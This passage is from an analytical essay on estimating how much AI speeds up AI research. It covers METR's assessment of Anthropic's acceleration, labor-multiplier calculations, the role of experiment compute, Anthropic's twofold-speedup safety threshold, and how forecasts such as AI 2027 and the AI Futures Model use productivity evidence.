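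Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4x. METR offers two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the 1.4x estimate too low.

Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The scores no longer fit that pattern when internal models are included. Anthropic's system card for a recent Haiku model had given a speedup of about 1.7x, and the newest internal models raised it to 1.9x.

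Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised by 1.3x or 3x. AP (2026) makes the broader claim that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR is uncertain how benchmark gains relate to broader abilities, and Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum score on many of the benchmarks.

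METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial pickup in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". The gain so far therefore seems to come mostly from people working with AI, which is the kind of gain a labor multiplier describes.

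Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. An estimate of algorithmic progress would have been especially useful to modelers, because it would have replaced the assumption that two thirds of progress comes from algorithms. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

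Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not share the unredacted report, because the redacted information could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify. Anthropic's agreement is some evidence for METR's conclusions, since in April the company had put the speedup well below 2x, but it is not independent evidence.

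### The labor multiplier behind a 1.9x pace

Greenblatt's formulas turn METR's figures into a labor multiplier in three steps, assuming that compute for experiments kept growing as it had before.

1. The pace rose by 0.9 of its old level. If AI caused 80% of that rise, it added 0.72, so AI alone would have made overall progress 1.72 times as fast.
2. With two thirds of progress coming from algorithms, this takes an R&D speedup of (1.72 − ⅓) / ⅔, or 2.08x.
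3. The labor multiplier is then 2.08^(1/0.55), or about 3.8x.

The table repeats the calculation for METR's other estimates and for Greenblatt's other exponents.

| Measured pace | Labor exponent 0.3 | Labor exponent 0.55 | Labor exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x (lowest of the alternative analyses) | 1.5x | 1.2x | 1.2x |
| 1.4x (all developers included) | 3.7x | 2.0x | 1.8x |
| 1.5x (bottom of the interval) | 4.8x | 2.4x | 2.0x |
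| 1.9x (main estimate) | 11x | 3.8x | 2.8x |
| 2.8x (top of the interval) | 46x | 8.1x | 5.2x |

Errors grow when the formula is used to calculate the labor multiplier from the R&D speedup. METR's interval of 1.5x to 2.8x becomes a range of 2.4x to 8.1x for labor, even if the exponent and the 80% are exactly right. In the other direction, raising the labor multiplier from 2.83 to 4 increases the R&D speedup only from 1.77x to 2.1x.

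The central estimate of 3.8x is close to the 4x from Anthropic's March poll and above Kwa's 2.83x. But the all-developer estimate is 2.0x, well within the range that the code counts support, so the benchmark data cannot show whether the survey or the code count was more accurate. The data are evidence against the smallest estimates, however. Greenblatt's guess of 1.55x in April implies overall progress only 1.2 times as fast, and Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15x to 1.3x this year. A pace that low is outside METR's interval, though some of the alternative analyses allow it.

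The dates do not quite match either. Kwa's figure describes the second quarter of 2026 and leaves out help with work other than code. The poll took place in March, while METR's benchmark estimate averages over a year in which the models kept improving. If AI contributed little at the start of that year, the labor multiplier at the end should be higher than the average.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) gets a much larger number from the same assessment. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted version. Cotra reasons that if AI doubles overall progress, algorithms must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain, and gives labor and experiment compute equal weight. The labor multiplier is therefore the square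 of the wider range, or 4x to 9x.

Cotra then adds an effect that Greenblatt deliberately leaves out of his formula. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labor. Before AI mattered, companies offset this by hiring people and buying chips at a steady rate. Suppose the combined input of labor and compute had to grow 50% a year (an invented figure) just to hold the old pace of algorithmic progress. At double that pace, discoveries become harder twice as fast, so the input has to grow by a factor of 1.5² a year, an increase of 125%. After six months, the company needs about 1.22 times the input that its usual growth provides, on top of the doubling needed to reach the faster pace. If AI has to supply all the extra input through labor, with an exponent of one half, the required labor multiplier rises from 4x to 6x. Cotra roughly estimates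 that the multiplier needed by late 2026 is 10x.

Cotra finds that this fits surprisingly well with informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their gain from the newest internal models at about 12x. The agreement is weak support, because Cotra calls the 10x very uncertain and Anthropic itself thought its earlier, more formal survey had probably overstated the gain. In Greenblatt's formulas, a labor multiplier of 12 would make overall progress almost three times as fast, which is at the top of what METR considers plausible. So either returns diminish as Cotra describes, or the staff's estimate is too high.

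### Growth in experiment compute

Both calculations assume that Anthropic's compute for experiments grew no faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it almost certainly grew faster. When researchers can test more ideas, a company has a strong reason to buy or free up the chips to test them on.

Greenblatt's formula shows how strong that reason is. The value of one more chip is proportional to (labor / compute)^0.55, so if AI doubles labor, an extra chip becomes 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as valuable. If chips still cost the same, the company should keep adding them until compute has doubled too. Research then goes twice as fast, with 55% of the gain coming from labor and 45% from compute on a logarithmic scale.

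Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that 44 of the 80 percentage points METR credits to AI come from AI's effect on labor and 36 from the additional compute. The other 20% has some other cause. AI's direct share is therefore less than half of the total.

The required labor multiplier depends heavily on how much compute grew. The 2.08x R&D speedup calculated above requires 3.8x labor if compute stayed on its old path, but only 2.08x if compute grew in proportion to labor. In the second case, Kwa's 2.83x would be more than enough to explain what METR observed, without a 4x or 10x gain per researcher.

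Tadepalli infers this growth in compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than observing it. The interviews in METR's assessment provide some support. One researcher said that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which work, and another said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Tadepalli notes that it did not rule out faster growth in compute for experiments.

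The weakest assumption is that the cost per chip stays the same as a company uses more of them. To use more, Anthropic has to buy new chips or take them from training and from serving customers, and the cost of either could rise quickly. Tadepalli calculates that labor would account for 80% of the joint gain from labor and compute only if the cost of an additional chip rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling of compute. A company might also be slow to reallocate its chips, but for labor to account for 80%, Anthropic would have had to make less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe because AI companies revisit the decision constantly.

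One could also defend a large share for AI by claiming that labor matters far more than compute, with an exponent of perhaps 0.9. Tadepalli responds that, by Epoch AI's estimates, AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute. Under Cobb-Douglas, a company that spends its money well divides it between labor and compute in proportion to their exponents, so labor's exponent should be below one half. This argument also counts slightly against Greenblatt's 0.55.

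Part of the disagreement with METR is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic added chips because AI had made them worth adding, then neither the extra labor nor the extra compute would have appeared without AI, and METR could reasonably credit AI with both. Tadepalli separates the two to estimate how much faster research would have gone with AI but without the added chips. This matters to Tadepalli because the estimate makes limits on research compute look like a more effective form of regulation. Modelers also need to separate the two, because a model that takes a labor multiplier of 3.8x from METR's data and then lets compute grow in response would count the same chips twice.

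Anthropic could resolve much of this with its own records. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers publish how they allocate their compute, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. A single snapshot cannot show whether experiment compute grew faster after October 2025 than before, so a series going back to 2024 would be more useful.

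### The August risk report

Three months before METR's assessment, Anthropic published a lower estimate. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company's August 2026 Risk Report said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled the pace.

METR also read a private version, which was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2x. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems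 right, because the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and the public wording implied that it could.

The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speedup. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, Anthropic crosses the threshold when overall capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI automating research, rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

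METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this early warning threshold. Cotra concluded from the November assessment that Anthropic had crossed it by then. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

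Tadepalli's objection matters for the second condition. If the 44% share is right, AI's effect on labor alone would have made overall progress about 1.4 times as fast, and the extra experiment compute would have brought that to about 1.7. Someone could argue that Anthropic remains below the threshold because the extra compute is a separate input, but counting it as a consequence of automation would support Cotra's view. It is unclear from Cotra's summary of the policy which reading applies.

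## How forecasts of AI progress have used this evidence

Most forecasts of when AI research will be automated include an estimate of how much AI already speeds it up. Forecasters first had to estimate this speedup with almost no evidence, and they use different methods to convert it into dates.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI companies automating their own research by the end of 2027. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

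These forecasts used a research speedup as their present-day input. Jurkovic guessed that the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022 to 2024 had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster, and that the speedup would be 5% to 60% once agents matched the best people on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning engineering problems. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) say the speedup estimates in *Takeoff Forecast* came from reasoning about the research process and from surveys of AI researchers.

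The forecasters assumed that research would speed up less than coding. Lifland and Jurkovic suggested that a 50% productivity gain might make algorithmic progress 15% faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland converted a 100-fold speedup in coding into research that goes about 5 times as fast, because people would still have to wait for experiments, interpret them and choose the next ones. Both conversions amount to raising the initial speedup to the power of about 0.35, which is more cautious than Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55.

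The speedup assumed for the present day has a moderate effect on the forecast date. Lifland's median estimates are that getting from matching the best people on RE-Bench to a superhuman coder would take about 42 months at the 2024 pace of progress, and that algorithms would be improving 8.5 times as fast by the end. If algorithms account for half of progress, a simplified calculation gives about 30 months with a starting speedup of 5%, and 21 months with one of 60%.

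A programming error had a comparable effect, shifting the median date by about nine months according to a later estimate by Lifland and Jurkovic. The forecasters meant the gain above 1x to grow exponentially, which would have made the speedup 1.87x halfway from 1.1x to 8.5x. Their code made the whole multiplier grow exponentially, so the speedup at the halfway point was 3.06x. In May 2025, Lifland also changed the model to better account for diminishing returns to research, which delayed the median by 8 months in one version and 13 in another.

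The critique *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* focuses on the later speedups. (Amdahl's law says that when only part of a job is sped up, the remaining parts limit how much faster the whole job can get.) AI 2027's own estimates imply that getting from a superhuman coder to superintelligence would take well over a century without AI's help or more compute. The forecast shortens this to about a year by assuming that research speeds up 5-fold, then 25-fold, 250-fold and finally 2,000-fold. No productivity study could test those numbers in 2025, so the present-day input matters much less for this part of the forecast.

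### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project replaced these models with the AI Futures Model in December 2025. It forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The first version set the capability required for this milestone by extrapolating METR's time horizons. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

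In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set that capability, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. The forecasters give coding uplift the most weight. They explain it with a three-parameter model in which the gain above 1x doubles at regular intervals:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂[(final uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)]

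Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and a final uplift of 20x. The formula gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which implies that the automated coder arrives in about May 2028.

The forecasters combined three pieces of evidence to reach the 2x figure. The first was the 1.04x for new recruits in METR's second trial, which Kokotajlo treated as something like a lower bound because of the trial's selection effects. The second was Anthropic's staff survey, which gave 4x. The third was a private estimate by Greenblatt that AI multiplied research labor by 1.7. His estimate covers all research work, and the forecasters expected the figure for coding to be higher. The table shows how many months remain for each of these starting points, with a final uplift of 20x.

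| Present coding uplift | Gain doubles every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 31 | 44 | 62 |
| 1.7x | 17 | 24 | 33 |
| 2x | 15 | 21 | 30 |
| 4x | 9 | 13 | 19 |

Choosing 4x instead of 2x brings the date forward by 8 months at Kokotajlo's doubling time, and choosing 1.04x delays it by almost two years. Raising the final uplift to 32x, the median in the full model, adds only three or four months. The full model also includes changes in compute and staffing, and its forecasts of overall progress account for how compute limits research.

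The forecasters found it encouraging that methods based on time horizons, revenue and uplift gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measurements, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods. They acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views, and that Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before choosing his own values for it.

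### A simpler model with eight parameters

Kwa thought the original AI Futures Model, with 33 parameters, was too complex and too sensitive to time horizons. In February 2026, METR (2026) published Kwa's alternative, which has eight parameters and no time horizons. It represents present-day productivity by f, the share of AI research tasks that AI has automated. People do only the remaining tasks, and the automated ones never hold them up, so

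labor multiplier = 1 / (1 − f)

Kwa assumed that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which gives a labor multiplier of 1.33x to 2x. This range came from other forecasting models and from "asking around". The model raises labor to a small exponent, so with mid-range parameter values, a labor multiplier of 2 makes research only about 1.16 times as fast.

Kwa's median date for 99% automation was 2032, and the productivity input had only a modest effect on it. At the model's initial growth rates, AI takes about 1.2 years to go from automating 25% of research to automating 50%, so varying the input across its whole range shifts the date by roughly a year. The date depends more on how quickly better models automate additional tasks and how fast software improvements become harder to find.

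The formula can't represent a tool that slows people down, because the 0.84x from METR's first trial would mean AI had automated −19% of the work. The 1.04x and 1.22x from the second trial correspond to 4% and 18%, both below Kwa's range. Kwa's later estimate of 2.5x for Anthropic corresponds to 60%. Starting from the middle of Kwa's range in January, the model would have reached only about 1.8x by the second quarter, so Anthropic appears to have been ahead of the model's central path.

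### METR's forecasting pilot

In August 2025, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Respondents estimated the probability that AI progress would triple in speed, defined as effective compute growing by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines growth in training compute with the compute saved by better algorithms.

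The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR asked how these forecasts would change if AI systems reached certain capabilities, but the survey had no input for present-day productivity. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median would rise to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%. If AI beat people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks, neither group's forecast would change much, because many participants already expected this by 2027.

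A new productivity measurement therefore has no fixed effect on these forecasts. The survey's results are also fragile, since it had only 18 participants, who disagreed by several orders of magnitude on some questions. But it does illustrate that some evidence is too widely expected to change a forecast. METR's November 2026 results on coding and optimization tasks are close to the RE-Bench result that participants had said they would learn little from.

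### Reactions to the 2025 slowdown

METR's first trial appeared three months after *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. AI's effect on research was one of the measures that lagged, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate for early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the year. They cited the trial alongside a later Anthropic survey, which found a median coding uplift of 2x, and noted that a 2x uplift in coding would mean a much smaller uplift for research as a whole.

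A commenter on wunan's forum post about Anthropic's survey was harsher, replying to the survey's reports of large gains with "I basically just don't believe it" and citing the tendency of developers in METR's trial to overestimate their speedup. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's grading suspected instead that forecasters were underestimating uplift because so little of the data came from measured working time.

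Other forecasters based their revisions on what new models could do. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt moved his forecast later after seeing GPT-5 and the year's benchmark results. Full automation of AI research before 2028 now seemed to him to require a trend-breaking breakthrough. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he moved his forecast earlier after several models in a row exceeded expectations.

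The AI Futures Project was right to lower its estimate for early 2025, the period the trial measured. But a low estimate for early 2025 doesn't imply a later date for the automated coder. Suppose coding uplift was 2x in August 2026. If it was 1.3x in March 2025, the gain above 1x doubled about every 10 months. If it was only 1.05x, the gain doubled about every 4 months. Extending the faster trend to 20x puts the automated coder about two years earlier than extending the slower one. The slowdown is evidence for a later date only if it also lowers the estimate for today's tools or for how fast they are improving.

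Later measurements have not supported the view that AI's effect would stay negligible. METR's second trial and the Microsoft field study both found gains of up to about a quarter. Greenblatt's formulas, applied to METR's November assessment of Anthropic, give an R&D speedup of about 2.1x, compared with the 1.9x that *AI 2027* depicted by the end of 2026. However, the scenario's figure held compute fixed. If Anthropic's compute for experiments grew in proportion to its labor, AI's effect with compute fixed would be only about 1.5x. The scenario's 1.9x looked much too high in February but is now within the plausible range for at least one company.

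### Recurring errors

None of these forecasts simply uses a trial's speedup on tasks as its labor multiplier, but Kwa's model makes that mistake easy. Kwa suggests estimating f from developer trials or coding transcripts, but the model does not separate coding from the rest of research. For the researcher in the earlier example, entering the 4x speedup on coding would mean AI had automated 75% of the job, while entering the old-task uplift of 1.6x for the whole day gives about 38%.

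Anthropic's survey measured self-reported individual productivity, with a median gain of 2x, whereas the figures in *AI 2027* describe the pace of algorithmic progress. According to the thread that wunan quoted, even *AI 2027* would have underestimated progress if the 2x median were accurate, but this treats a labor multiplier as a research speedup. Under the conversion in *Timelines Forecast*, a 2x productivity gain makes algorithms improve only about 1.27 times as fast.

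The reply to that thread carries an early-2025 result forward, using it to dismiss reports about much better models.

The August version of the AI Futures Model fits a trend from a median of 1.25x in Anthropic's survey about Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to the 4x for Mythos Preview about seven months later. The gain above 1x rose 12-fold, so it doubled about every two months. But the first survey selected respondents from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, while the second polled 130 people from research teams and reported a geometric mean rather than a median.

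The forecasters lengthened the two-month figure to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above the long-term trend in capabilities, and Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly out of deference to colleagues. They also argued that employees' tendency to exaggerate would not create a false trend unless it had grown over time. That argument holds if respondents always exaggerate the gain above 1x by the same proportion, but not if the respondents or the question change. The true growth may have been even faster if heavy users gain more than their colleagues, so the direction of the error is unclear.

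The calculation is also very sensitive to the first number, because 1.25x is close to 1x. Anthropic's August 2025 survey of 132 employees gave an average of 1.5x. Starting from 1.5x instead doubles the initial gain and lengthens the unadjusted doubling time from 2.0 to 2.7 months.

Respondents to METR's survey of technical workers recalled a value uplift of 1.3x in March 2025 and reported 2x a year later, so their gain over 1x doubled about every 7 months. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, that rate puts the automated coder in early 2029 instead of May 2028. Recollections are unreliable, and most of these respondents don't work at leading AI companies, but at least the same people answered about both dates.

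### Uplift or observed progress

The best argument for using a rough uplift estimate is that the alternatives also rest on guesses. Kwa found that changing one parameter of the original AI Futures Model, which determines whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Forecasters also disagree about how long a time horizon full automation requires. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland's median estimate of the horizon needed for a superhuman coder was 10 years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years, while Jurkovic's median was six weeks. The uplift at which coding is fully automated is easier to estimate, and changing it from 20x to 32x hardly affects the forecast date.

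Explicit numbers also make a forecast's errors easier to find. *AI 2027* gave figures for AI's effect on research, so its forecasters could later see that their starting estimate was too high and correct it. A forecaster who includes current productivity only in an overall intuition has no separate estimate to correct.

Kwa also argued that uplift could give much tighter confidence intervals than time horizons. The evidence so far does not support that, since starting estimates of uplift range from 1.04x to 4x, which puts forecast dates more than two and a half years apart at the same doubling time. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that time horizons are easier to measure. METR can test every new model on the same tasks, but nobody has repeated an uplift study every six months with the same kind of participants.

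Time horizons can also mislead forecasters. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. A month later, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the prediction seemed much too conservative and that more than 100 hours was likely. In November, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Because the task sets differ, this result doesn't settle which prediction was better, but the revision shows how much one new model can change a forecast based on horizons.

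Cotra also doubts that horizons will remain meaningful for much longer tasks. A team can divide up a project that takes months, though it can't usefully divide an hour of debugging one program. If AI systems can split up large projects in the same way, a system that reliably completes two-week tasks might make steady progress on projects of almost any length. Its measured horizon could then rise very quickly without a similar jump in its underlying ability.

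The observed pace of progress avoids both problems because it includes all of AI's contributions, including any that a survey or test would miss. But a speedup can be observed only after it has happened, and the pace of progress does not separate AI's effect from that of additional compute or staff.

Forecasters can still use it to check an uplift estimate. If Kokotajlo's 2x applied to all research labor, Greenblatt's formulas would make overall progress about 1.3 times as fast if compute for experiments followed its previous trend, and about 1.7 times as fast if that compute also doubled. METR's figures for Anthropic imply that AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Either the August input was too low for Anthropic, or much of the company's acceleration came from giving its researchers more compute.
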